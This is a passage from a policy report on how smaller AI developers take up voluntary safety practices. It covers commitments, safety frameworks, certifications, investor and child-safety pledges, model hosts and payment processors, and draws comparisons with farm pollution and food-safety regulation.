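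The individual answers show which practices companies were willing to publicise. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only five had published safety evaluations, and all five were Forum members. Three of the four start-ups got a point for testing by outsiders, compared with one of the six large non-members, but none of the start-ups got a point for testing by their own staff. With so few companies this could be chance, but it would make sense for a small firm to contract outside testers instead of keeping its own on staff.

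The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Ten of the 16 scored zero in the paper's tables, and the average was 23 per cent. Some of these companies may have had good security without disclosing it. Others mostly did not develop models, so the commitment made little sense for them. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments tailor future commitments to a company's role in the supply chain. This would also spare smaller developers from making promises about work they don't do.

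These scores don't measure whether the pledge changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues did not score companies that had never signed. OpenAI might have done just as much without a pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report what they changed because of the pledge, though companies would have an obvious reason to give it credit.

### Whether joining the Forum improves practice

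If joining the Frontier Model Forum makes companies safer, smaller developers might benefit from joining it or starting something similar. Membership could help because the Forum publishes technical reports partly meant to help companies meet their voluntary commitments, and its members exchange information about risks.

Part of the gap between members and non-members comes from the scoring itself. Two of the 30 questions were about sharing information with other companies and belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and every member got both points. Without those questions, members averaged 73 per cent and non-members 42 per cent, so the two questions explain only about three points of the 34-point gap.

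The timing is weak evidence that membership raised the companies' scores. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, the same month that they signed the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders averaged 78 per cent and the two later members 67 per cent, a gap that one would expect if the benefits of membership grew with time, but also if the companies most interested in safety had founded the Forum. Amazon and Meta had been members for only about seven months when the scoring period ended, yet both were 13 points ahead of IBM, the best non-member. The scores also include work from as early as the start of 2023, before the Forum existed.

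Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 also scored higher, averaging 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. This comparison adds little, because six of the seven July signatories were the Forum's members. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 37 per cent. This suggests that the members differed in more than their willingness to sign early, but one company is very weak evidence.

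The most plausible explanation is that members already differed from non-members before joining. They were developing some of the most capable models, which the commitments were mainly written to cover, and they had safety teams whose work they could publish. The Forum's technical reports are public, so non-members could have used them too. Membership is therefore a useful sign of which companies publish safety work, but joining alone is unlikely to change much for a founder's company.

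A better test would score a new member's documents for the year before and the year after it joined the Forum, then score a similar company that stayed out over the same period. If the new member improved more, the Forum would deserve some of the credit. The farm surveys' results on membership are of little use in predicting the outcome, because the Forum, unlike many farm organisations, exists to promote the practices being measured.

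### Who kept the Seoul promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks, and four more joined later. This promise is easier to check than the White House commitments because it required a public document.

Twelve of the 20 developers had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

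Start-ups were less likely than large companies to keep this promise. Of the seven start-ups that had signed, not counting the frontier developers Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, only Cohere and Magic had published a framework. All nine large companies had published something, though IBM's and Samsung's documents were narrower than the others. Writing a framework may be a bigger burden for a small company. Different expectations from the Chinese government could also explain the result, since three of the five start-ups that did not publish are Chinese.

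Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to early June 2026, found that Z.ai still had no published framework. A few months later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that could build working attacks on Firefox. The index ranked Mistral last of nine companies and urged it to publish a full framework. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but a panel of seven outside experts did the grading. Under the EU's code of practice, a company can give a framework to European regulators without publishing it, so the public record may be incomplete. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise by publishing no framework.

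Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, shows how a small company can keep such a promise cheaply. Its policy names four dangers to watch for, including cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, and commits the company to developing detailed tests before it releases a frontier coding model. Most of the expense therefore comes later, and only if Magic prepares to release such a model. This is reasonable for a company whose models are not yet dangerous, but it means that having a framework is poor evidence that a company is currently testing its models.

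The frameworks also differ greatly in content. METR checked each one for nine common elements, such as a capability level that would require new safeguards. Stelling and colleagues, at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored how specific the commitments were, using 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Company | METR's nine elements | What is missing | SaferAI score |
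|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 9 | Nothing | 24% |
| Magic | 7 | Conditions for halting a release, and measures to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds, weight security, conditions for halting development, and measures to bring out full abilities | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds, conditions for halting release or development, measures to bring out full abilities, and a testing schedule | 8% |

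The median score for the twelve companies was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's 34 per cent. Scores were low partly because the criteria describe what established industries do. Cohere's score of 8 per cent also reflects a disagreement about which risks matter. In its framework, Cohere concentrates on harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, and rejects some catastrophic scenarios because it considers the research behind them immature. A company that sells to businesses could reasonably start with the harms Cohere chose, but it would get little credit for that on a scale designed for catastrophic risks.

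G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, came third, ahead of Google DeepMind. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so the high score may show that expert advice improves a framework, or that advisers favour documents that follow their own advice. Smaller companies could also borrow from published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best provision on each criterion would score 51 per cent. METR has also drafted an example framework for developers behind the frontier. A start-up could easily copy good provisions, but that would not make them less expensive to carry out.

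A company that publishes a framework may not keep to it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to stop on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Farm researchers would count this as a form of disadoption, and an auditor who recorded only whether each company had a framework would miss it.

### Small companies that publish more than large ones

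Some small developers are more open than most of their larger rivals. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and how people use them. The average score was about 41. Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, both scored more than one standard deviation above average. IBM scored highest, with 95, a record for the index.

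Willingness to take part may explain some of these results. The organisers approached 23 companies. Seven prepared their own reports, and the organisers wrote six more. A company that answers the questions can disclose facts that an outsider would never find, so it can raise its score without changing how it develops models. Disclosure therefore takes fairly little work for a small company, which has fewer models to describe and fewer departments that must agree to the answers. Writer and AI21 Labs show that a small developer can do it, but two examples are weak evidence of how many would.

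A high transparency score also doesn't guarantee safety work. IBM, which came first in this index, passed 53 per cent of the White House checks but got no points in them for internal or external adversarial testing of its models. It had also not published the framework for severe risks that it promised in Seoul. A customer who chose a supplier by its transparency score would learn a lot about how the supplier built its model, but might not know whether anyone had tested the model by trying to make it do harm.

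## Customers, investors, suppliers and advisers as channels to smaller AI developers

Most of the people in a position to ask a smaller AI developer about safety are employees of businesses it already deals with, rather than public advisers. These businesses include its customers, its investors, the company that supplies its model and the website that hosts its files. As intermediaries, some pass on advice about safety practices devised elsewhere, while others make those practices a condition of doing business.

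### Customers and certificates

Business customers may ask a start-up for a SOC 2 report on how it protects their data. Scytale, which sells help with compliance, advertised on billboards and an LED truck during New York's Tech Week, warning start-ups that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 and they didn't have it (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI*). The campaign is poor evidence of how many sales start-ups lose for lack of a report, since Scytale profits when they worry about it. But customers probably do ask, because most of the AI agents that Staufer and colleagues audited came with a documented security or compliance standard.

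A start-up can get a SOC 2 report without testing its model. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 leaves out the risks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to make an agent misbehave.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard specifically for AI. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), it contains 38 controls and requires a company to assess the risks of its AI, including potentially serious effects on people. Certification is voluntary. A certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year, so a small firm has to keep paying for it.

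The auditor examines how the company manages AI, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from a technical specification for a particular system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a certified company whose AI agent acts without waiting for approval must at least have written down that the system takes actions. This is a minimal requirement, but many of the developers who left the risk section of their model cards blank would not meet it.

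Nobody seems to know how many smaller developers hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on adoption as thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of certificates worldwide, lists 96,709 for the older information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 but has no entry for 42001.

Some certificates may not even be good evidence of paperwork. Corporate Compliance Insights describes allegations by anonymous former customers of Delve, a compliance start-up, that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports prepared through Delve were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. If they are right, hundreds of companies paid for a certificate that had little to do with their own security, and any of their customers who relied only on the auditor's signature would not have noticed. Zeltser describes a more ordinary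 weakness, which is that companies choose their own auditors, and auditors compete for repeat business by promising to be fast and easy.

Customers also have little reason to ask about harm to others. A bank buying a customer-service agent gains nothing from a test of whether the underlying model could help attack someone else's network.

### An insurer that writes its own standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, sells insurance for AI agents and has written a standard, AIUC-1, for the companies that make them. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the company presents the standard as a "SOC-2 for AI agents". The founders told Fortune (2025) that insurers track what goes wrong and can require customers to take precautions.

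AIUC-1 comes closer to testing behaviour than the other certificates. It has more than 50 controls, and Zeltser reports that AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. The auditing company LRQA describes thousands of simulated attacks on each agent every quarter. However, the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The company seeking a certificate therefore decides which product to submit and which of its tools and data to include, so a customer could be using a version that nobody tested.

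AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies, whose ratings were too generous before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the companies they rated were paying them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed, which is reasonable to the extent that AIUC carries the risk itself. But other companies may be bearing some of the losses. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, said certification had allowed "leading insurers" to cover its agents.

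LRQA names ElevenLabs, Intercom and UiPath as early adopters. ElevenLabs had just raised $500 million and had users at more than three quarters of the Fortune 500. A firm of that size can afford quarterly tests and has the kind of customers that ask for them, so its adoption doesn't show whether a firm of twelve people would sign up.

### What investors asked of start-ups

In November 2023, Responsible Innovation Labs, a group of technology investors and founders, published voluntary AI commitments for start-ups and the people who fund them. The group complained in its *Overview* that no existing AI initiative was adequately focused on start-ups or adopted by them. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, signatories were to encourage five practices: putting someone in charge of AI governance, being open about how a system works, forecasting its risks and benefits, testing its safety,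 and making regular improvements. A longer protocol explained how to do each.

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, supported the launch, and Axios (2023) counted 35 investors among the signatories, including General Catalyst and Bain Capital. Investors could be a powerful channel because founders depend on them for further funding. But Government Technology reported that the commitments were general and had no clear enforcement mechanism. There seems to be no public record of a signatory refusing to fund a start-up that didn't test its product, or of how many start-ups used the protocol.

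Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is one of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley, responded to the framework with "Absolutely not." So a founder who dislikes one investor's conditions may be able to go to another. The survey evidence on whether investors encourage ethics principles was contradictory, and a pledge with no enforcement probably wouldn't have a clearer effect.

Raising money can also get in the way of safety work. Metaphysic, which makes AI-generated video for film studios, reported no new progress on its child-safety commitments in October 2024 and explained that it was in the middle of a funding process.

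### A pledge with progress reports

Metaphysic made those commitments to Thorn, a child-safety organisation. In April 2024 Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, began asking AI companies to adopt principles for preventing sexual abuse material involving children. Eleven companies had signed by the first annual report, including Metaphysic, Mistral, Stability AI, Invoke (which sells image-generation software) and Civitai (a website where people share image models). Companies also agreed to report what they had done, which makes this the best-documented voluntary scheme that smaller developers have joined.

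Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic reported every quarter at first. The figures below come from Thorn (2025) and the annual report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025).

| What the company reported | October 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai: abusive prompts detected | Over 120,000 | Over 252,000 | 338,292 |
| Invoke: abusive prompts detected | 73 | 2,822 | 3,302 |
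| Metaphysic: trial runs of adversarial testing | None reported | 2 | 2 |

The prompt counts show that the companies were monitoring their users, but not whether abuse fell. Invoke's total rose by about 2,750 in one quarter and by 480 in the next. The larger rise came as the company replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own, which errs towards false alarms, so better detection, more false alarms and more abuse could all have contributed.

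Thorn's lists of unfinished work are more informative. In July 2024, Thorn noted that Metaphysic did not systematically test whether its models could produce abusive material. The company had carried out two trial runs by January, but the annual report still listed regular testing as missing. The lack of regular testing may matter less than it seems, because only Metaphysic's employees could use the models and moderators checked all the output. Civitai reported no progress in October 2024, citing other priorities, but by January it was scanning generated images for signs of minors and had removed 183 models designed to produce abuse material.

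The reports may have prompted that recovery, since a company may not want to admit twice in a row that it has done nothing. This is uncertain because journalists were also scrutinising Civitai, and nobody compared it with a similar website that had not signed. Thorn has since moved to annual reports, which would make it harder to spot a company that did nothing for one quarter.

Thorn didn't verify any of the figures, and some are less impressive than they look. Mistral reported checking 100 per cent of its datasets for child abuse material but, according to a footnote, this refers to a general nudity filter. Thorn's one-year review, also called *Safety by Design* (2025), warns that such filters can miss the distinctive signs of this material.

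The small companies may look worse than the large ones partly because they were more open. In the annual report's section on model development, Portnoff and Simpson compare promises with actions for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral, which had agreed to the comparison, but not for Google, Meta or OpenAI. Stability AI, like Amazon and Microsoft, sent a link to its own report.

Invoke also disclosed that it had spent $224,000 on research and development of protective tools by January 2025. This is one of the few real figures for a smaller company's spending on a voluntary safety practice, and it is about three times the cost of the $70,000 evaluation that the hypothetical start-up turned down.

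A small company could not carry out every part of the pledge with money alone. In the United States it is illegal to generate child abuse material, even to test whether a model can produce it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that developers either test harmless stand-ins for the forbidden combination or skip the testing. Better tests would need partnerships with police or reporting hotlines. A large company can negotiate these itself, but a small one probably needs an organisation like Thorn to do it on behalf of many firms.

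Thorn also supplies detection tools of the sort it recommends, so it has an interest in the advice, though this doesn't make the advice wrong. In California, farm advisers who earned commission on chemicals recommended no more of them than advisers who charged a fee. Mistral stopped using Thorn's service for matching images against known abuse material but remained in the scheme.

### Free tools and a proposal for AI extension agents

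Developers can use free software to act on safety even when no customer or investor demands it. In November 2024, the Columbia Convening, the San Francisco workshop on open models, gathered more than 45 specialists to map the available safety tools and find out why developers struggle with them. One tool they list, PAPILLON, uses an open model on the developer's own computer to rewrite requests so that no private data reaches a closed model. The appendix lists safety tests and rankings that developers can consult before choosing a model. Few of Gao and colleagues' interviewees described doing this.

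The free tools have gaps where small developers may most need help. François and colleagues found few tests for languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound, and limited defences against prompt injection. They argue that while regulation is unsettled, developers often act because they fear for their reputation, and that making safety measures easier to use could also strongly influence them. Reputation is a weaker motive for little-known developers. The workshop did not measure whether anyone adopted a tool as a result, and the farm trial of ready-made lease wording gives reason to doubt that making tools available is enough.

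Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, proposes in *A Smith-Lever Act for the AI Age?* (2025) that Congress have public universities send staff out to share research on AI, as the American extension service has done for farming. The Smith-Lever Act of 1914, which created the service, put the state agricultural universities in charge of taking research to people who would never attend them, through publications and demonstrations in the field. Extension staff went to local meetings, started clubs and got to know the farmers. Frazier complains that academics now publish in forms that are little use to a shop owner.

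Frazier's proposal is for small businesses that use AI and would do little directly for those that develop it. His agents would help a business use AI to buy supplies or hire staff, and teach it to recognise exaggerated claims and biased hiring tools. They would not show a start-up how to test a model or secure its weights. The proposal could help indirectly, because a business that has learned to question AI products may start asking its suppliers for evidence, though it would still ask mostly about risks to itself.

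An extension service for developers would need different staff from the young Americans Frazier imagines working in rural communities. A recent graduate could probably help someone fill in a model card, but evaluating whether a model can carry out a cyberattack takes specialists, who are scarce and would need regular retraining. A small service might do better to maintain a few shared tests and spend its visits showing developers how to run them.

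Public advisers would at least have nothing to sell, unlike Scytale, which recommends SOC 2, and AIUC, which recommends AIUC-1. A founder without a safety specialist can't easily tell whether either standard would reduce harm. A public adviser, like an extension agent in farming, could tell a firm that sorts photographs of machine parts that it doesn't need either one.

### Suppliers, hosts and payment companies

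Model suppliers can impose safety practices on developers without having to persuade them. OpenAI told Portnoff and Simpson that it bans developers who repeatedly break its rules on child safety. Suppliers can also pass on a practice without the customer doing anything. Mistral, for example, offered image generation through a model from Black Forest Labs and relied on that company to label the images as AI-generated. Mistral therefore inherited a label that anyone can remove, and it had not yet checked how well the label stood up to deliberate misuse.

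An open-weight developer has no such supplier, but it usually needs a website to distribute its models. Hugging Face bans unlawful content and sexual content made without consent. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that the site's policy doesn't explicitly forbid models that imitate real people. Kale and colleagues write that hosting sites generally prohibit models that can produce child abuse material but vary in how they enforce the rule. Thorn's one-year review calls hosts and search engines "untapped chokepoints" because they don't consistently check models before making them available.

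Hosts in turn depend on the companies that process their card payments, and in 2025 those companies caused a much larger change than any certificate or pledge is known to have caused. In May, Civitai announced that it would have to suspend card payments, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it also banned models designed to imitate real people, which users had used to make pornography of women without their consent. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai blamed pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a rival, Tensor.Art, announced temporary restrictions under the same pressure.

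Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. Volunteers then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", and built a separate website for finding them. If those were the only copies, the ban put about nine tenths of the models out of easy reach. But there were certainly other copies, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that people may have kept models on their own machines or shared them privately.

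Payment companies also apply pressure imprecisely. They wanted to avoid association with a kind of content, but 404 Media notes that the deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have used for satire. Payment companies have no obvious reason to care whether a developer tests a model for its ability to write cyberattacks.

### Hobbyists

A hobbyist who gives models away has no business customers, no investors and nothing to insure. Making such models has also become cheap. Many hobbyists train LoRA adapters, small files that change what a large model produces without retraining the whole model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that adapters made up 80 per cent of the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, and that the number of deepfake models rose sharply in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs' Flux models made customisation cheaper.

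*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examined how far hosts' rules reach such people by searching eight model-sharing sites for image models openly advertised for a use that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. It found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately. About three quarters were for sexual content, more than a third infringed intellectual property, and some did both. Some of these models probably complied with the rules of the site that hosted them, because the study combined the rules of seven sites.

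About 41 per cent of the models had copies on other sites, and 12 per cent were still available after the original host had banned them. Many were listed on CivArchive, which links to files stored elsewhere and has no published content policy. A large number of models moved to CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The number of banned models in circulation is probably higher, because the researchers searched for revealing keywords and would have missed a model with a name such as "Test model".

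Some developers who look like hobbyists are running businesses. Wang, Xu and Lin traced 668 models to one campaign that had completed 914 paid commissions. Payment companies can reach these sellers, and also the two services that let customers run online 3,930 of the models they studied. Reaching the two services would take far less work than finding the people who made the models.

Most hobbyists are probably just careless or unaware, so advice could help them, though not those who set out to make abusive models. An extension agent could hardly visit them, because they are spread across the world and often use pseudonyms. But every one of them goes through a host to upload a model, and *Deepfakes on Demand* suggests that hosts could require people to describe their training data and safeguards when they do. Hobbyists do pay attention to hosts' rules when it suits them. Some put forbidden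 words in a model's description so that other sites would block anyone who tried to steal and re-upload it.

Safety checks in the software that runs models can reach even people who never upload anything. The free version of Invoke's image generator, which people can run on their own computers, refuses to load models that Thorn has identified as built to produce child abuse material, as does the paid version. Both direct anyone who tries to use one for that purpose to a website offering help. An ordinary list of file fingerprints cannot catch a model that someone has altered, and a determined user could remove the check from open-source code. Invoke collects no data from the free version, so it doesn't know how often the check stops anyone.

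## When voluntary farm programmes gave way to regulation

Civitai's card processors forced it to change without waiting for a law. In farming, governments have more often forced change, usually after years of asking farmers to volunteer. Four of the best-known cases come from Florida, Maryland, California and New Zealand. But voluntary schemes in Iowa and Britain have lasted, and in 2024 the European Union dropped a proposed pesticide law.

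### Phosphorus in the Everglades

Sugar cane covers about 80 per cent of the Everglades Agricultural Area, a drained marsh south of Lake Okeechobee in Florida. The area's canals carry phosphorus, a nutrient in fertiliser and soil, into the Everglades wetlands, whose plants evolved with very little of it.

Florida first tried a voluntary approach with the dairy farms north of the lake. From 1981 the federal government paid 75 per cent of the cost of rebuilding a milking barn to treat its waste water, up to $50,000. The average rebuild cost about $100,000, so the farmer typically paid half. By 1987 farmers in the basin with the worst phosphorus pollution had rebuilt all but three of their barns and were working on those. But phosphorus in the lake had doubled between 1973 and 1984, and it was still near record levels. Scientists advising the state suspected that the lake bed and the surrounding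 land could hold no more phosphorus, so phosphorus from new runoff stayed in the water.

The sugar farms had no comparable programme. The regional water agency had diverted much of their drainage south towards the Everglades to protect the lake, and cattails there began to crowd out the native sawgrass. In October 1988 the federal prosecutor in Miami, Dexter Lehtinen, sued Florida and the agency for failing to enforce the state's own water-quality standards. Florida spent about $6 million on the case before a new governor, Lawton Chiles, admitted in court in May 1991 that the water was dirty. The settlement set a long-term phosphorus target of about 10 parts per billion.

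The regulation began before the Everglades Forever Act of 1994, to which people usually date it. According to the Florida Administrative Code's *Policy and Purpose*, the agency adopted its programme for the farms in December 1991 and added a phosphorus limit in 1992. The 1994 Act rewrote the state law behind the programme. Yoder (2019) explains in *Compelling collective action* that the farms must together keep their phosphorus each year at least 25 per cent below its level before regulation. The state agreed to this joint limit as a concession to the farmers' representatives. Each farm must also choose measures from an agreed list to control fertiliser, soil erosion and pumping, but it faces no individual penalty as long as the group meets its target.

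Small farms got no exemption, because the Florida Administrative Code's *General Permits for Use of Works of the District Within the Everglades* (1992) gives automatic permits only to small residential, commercial and industrial plots. Small farms that apply alone also pay more per acre. A new permit costs $1,880 plus $1.50 for each acre above 320, up to $30,000, according to the Florida Administrative Code's *Permit Application Processing Fee for Individual Permits in the EAA Basin*. A farm of 292 acres, the average for the 58 small businesses Yoder counts, would pay about $6.40 an acre, and a 5,000-acre farm about $1.80. But in practice most small farms share a pump with others, and one permit can cover them all. The 58 businesses together manage less than 4 per cent of the land, while two companies, Florida Crystals and U.S. Sugar, manage over 70 per cent.

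The farms have met the joint target every year. Over the first 22 years they averaged 55 per cent below the old level. The cut reached 62 per cent in the year to April 2025, according to Florida Politics, and 65 per cent in the following year, according to the South Florida Water Management District (2026). The Florida Farm Bureau (2026), which represents farmers, credits farmers' investment but also lists the wetlands the state built to treat the water. Those wetlands can't explain the farms' figure, because the agency takes its measurements as the water enters the wetlands.

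The farms met the target so easily that it may have been too weak. After cutting phosphorus by 65 per cent, they could have released more than twice as much and still complied. WLRN (2016) reports a 68 per cent cut in 1996, the first full year. Melodie Naja, chief scientist of the Everglades Foundation, an environmental group, found this surprising because such measures normally take several years to affect water quality. Some measures, such as pumping less, could work at once. Phosphorus releases may also have been unusually high in the baseline years, 1979 to 1988. No similar unregulated area exists to show how much phosphorus the farms would have released without the rule.

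The joint limit also allowed free riding. Our Land and Water's *How Farmers Worked Together to Protect the Florida Everglades*, written for farmers in New Zealand, reports that about a third of the farms had increased their phosphorus runoff, as had 45 of the area's 173 small drainage basins. Five basins still had more runoff per hectare than the whole area had averaged before regulation. *Watershed restoration in the Florida Everglades* (Yoder, Chowdhury and Hauck, 2020) tracked 166 basins monthly for 22 years and found that farmers across the area had changed how they managed water, but that many had not kept improving. Once the group is far below its limit, no farm has a regulatory reason to do more. Dawson and Segerson's model predicted a similar outcome.

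Regulation also gave farmers a reason to learn from one another. The agency publishes a map of phosphorus readings, and some farmers who saw that their neighbours were doing better asked them for advice. The biggest companies taxed themselves to fund research, which they used first to contest the 10-parts-per-billion standard and later to make the farm measures work better. Interviews in *Tracing social capital* (Yoder and Chowdhury, 2018) suggest that the court's targets pushed farmers to cooperate, although close ties among farmers also helped sustain the belief that the rules were unfair.

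Average phosphorus in Everglades water fell from 24 parts per billion in 1979–83 to 9 in 2011–16, a large improvement that came partly from treatment wetlands, which now cover about 60,000 acres. But Inside Climate News' *Pollution Persists in the Florida Everglades Despite 40-Year Restoration Effort, Report Says* (2026) reports that none of these wetlands fully met a new two-part limit on phosphorus in the water they release. The water agency blamed heavy rain in June 2024. Farmers can therefore comply fully with their own rule while the water leaving the wetlands still has too much phosphorus.

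### Nutrient plans in Maryland

From 1989, Maryland offered farmers free help with nutrient plans, which set out how much fertiliser and manure to put on each field. Advisers wrote plans for much of the state's cropland, but a written plan did not show that the farmer had followed it.

In the summer of 1997, thousands of fish, many with open sores, died in rivers on Maryland's Eastern Shore. Doctors found memory problems in people who had been on the water. Scientists blamed a microbe called *Pfiesteria*, which they thought was thriving on nutrients from chicken manure. The governor closed parts of three rivers and appointed a commission. In 1998 the state passed the Water Quality Improvement Act, which made nutrient plans compulsory.

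The Act exempted only the very smallest farms. It covered anyone with a gross farm income of at least $2,500 a year or at least 8,000 pounds of livestock (about eight beef cattle). Many farmers missed the first deadlines. Some objected to giving the state detailed information about their land, and in 2004 the legislature simplified the paperwork. Nearly all covered farms eventually had plans on file, but inspectors kept finding farms that did not follow their plans or had let them lapse.

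It is much harder to say whether the law made the rivers cleaner. Phosphorus from manure had been building up in Eastern Shore soils for decades, and in 2015 Maryland added stricter rules for fields that already contained too much. After the outbreak, researchers linked many of the sores to a water mould and disputed how toxic *Pfiesteria* was. The manure was a real problem, but the outbreak that persuaded legislators to act on it may have had a different cause.

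### Leafy greens in California

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published voluntary guidance on keeping fresh produce free of dangerous microbes. No public body routinely inspected farms to see whether they followed it, so there is no good measure of how many did. After repeated outbreaks, the FDA wrote to the lettuce industry in 2004 and 2005 to urge it to do more.

In September 2006, bagged spinach contaminated with *E. coli* made about 200 people ill and killed at least three. The FDA told Americans not to eat any fresh spinach, and growers with clean fields lost their sales too. Investigators later traced the contamination to a single field in San Benito County, where they found the same strain in cattle manure and in a wild pig.

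Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, had modelled when a food company would take precautions without any pressure from government. It would do so if

(Bv − Bo) + (p − q)L ≥ Cv

where Bv and Bo are its earnings with and without the precautions, before counting their cost. The chance of contamination is p without them and q with them, L is the company's loss if contamination occurs, and Cv is what the precautions cost. Suppose they cost $50,000 and reduce the chance of a $2 million loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. That saves the company an expected $20,000, so safer food would also have to bring in at least $30,000 in extra earnings. Segerson concludes that the market may work well where consumers and producers judge the risks correctly. Shoppers can't see bacteria on spinach.

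The formula covers only the company's own contamination. In 2006 careful growers also lost money because of other companies' contamination, which they could not prevent by spending more on their own fields. This gave the industry's leaders a strong reason to want everyone bound by safety standards, and in 2007 they set up the California Leafy Green Products Handler Marketing Agreement. Handlers, the companies that pack and sell the greens, could choose whether to sign. Those that signed had to buy only from farms that met the agreement's standards, and state inspectors checked compliance. The handlers that joined accounted for about 99 per cent of California's leafy greens.

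Major produce associations also called for federal rules. President Barack Obama signed a food-safety law in January 2011, and the FDA issued its produce rule in 2015. The rule exempts farms that sell no more than $25,000 of produce a year, adjusted for inflation. Farms with under $500,000 in food sales are exempt from most of its requirements if they sell mainly to consumers or to local shops and restaurants. Other small farms got one or two extra years to comply. The California agreement covers small growers only if they sell through a handler that has signed it.

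Compulsory standards did not end the outbreaks. In spring 2018, romaine lettuce from the Yuma region made 210 people ill and killed five, although most of the region is in Arizona, which had a similar agreement. The outbreak is weak evidence about the federal rule, because the FDA had not yet begun routine inspections under it and had postponed its requirements for irrigation water. The industry standards also harmed the environment. Some growers cleared plants from the edges of fields and streams because buyers wanted animals kept out, which undid conservation work that other public programmes had paid for.

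### Fencing streams on New Zealand dairy farms

Cows that wade into streams foul the water and break down the banks. After an angling and hunting organisation campaigned against "dirty dairying", the dairy cooperative Fonterra, which bought nearly all of New Zealand's milk, signed the Dairying and Clean Streams Accord with the government and regional councils in 2003. The accord aimed to keep dairy cattle out of 90 per cent of the larger streams, rivers and lakes by 2012.

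Fonterra reported that 84 per cent of farms had fenced off their streams, based on what farmers told its assessors. An independent survey commissioned by the agriculture ministry in 2011 found complete fencing on only 42 per cent of farms. The two figures may not be based on exactly the same test, but they are too far apart for anyone to have trusted the first. A second accord followed in 2013, and dairy companies began to make fencing a condition of collecting a farmer's milk. Within a few years, the companies reported that farmers had fenced more than 95 per cent of the waterways covered by the accord.

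Rivers in farming areas had been in poor condition for years, and clean water became an election issue in 2017. The government issued national stock-exclusion rules in 2020, though no single disaster had prompted them. Dairy farmers had to keep cattle out of lakes and out of rivers more than a metre wide by July 2023. The rules set no minimum herd size, so small dairy farms had to comply too.

Most dairy farmers had already put up fences, so the law probably added few on their land. It would have changed more on beef and deer farms, which the accords had not covered. But in 2024 a new government repealed the rules for beef cattle and deer that depended on a national map of low-lying land, while keeping the requirement for dairy farmers. The effect of the 2020 rules on river quality is still unclear, because it takes years to show and fencing does little about nitrogen that seeps through the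 soil.

### Two schemes that stayed voluntary

Iowa's rivers carry nitrogen and phosphorus to the Gulf of Mexico, where these nutrients feed algae that use up the oxygen other sea life needs. The state's 2013 Nutrient Reduction Strategy aims to cut both by 45 per cent. Large sewage works and factories must study how much they can remove and write that amount into their permits. Farmers may choose whether to do anything, although the target depends on them for most of the cut in nitrogen.

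The use of cover crops has grown from almost nothing. Iowa farmers planted about 1.3 million acres of them in 2022, according to that year's agricultural census, but they grew corn and soybeans on about 23 million acres. University of Iowa researchers found in 2018 that the state's nitrate load had risen since the early 2000s. In June 2025 the utility that supplies the Des Moines area banned lawn watering because its treatment plants could barely remove enough nitrate from river water to keep tap water within the legal limit.

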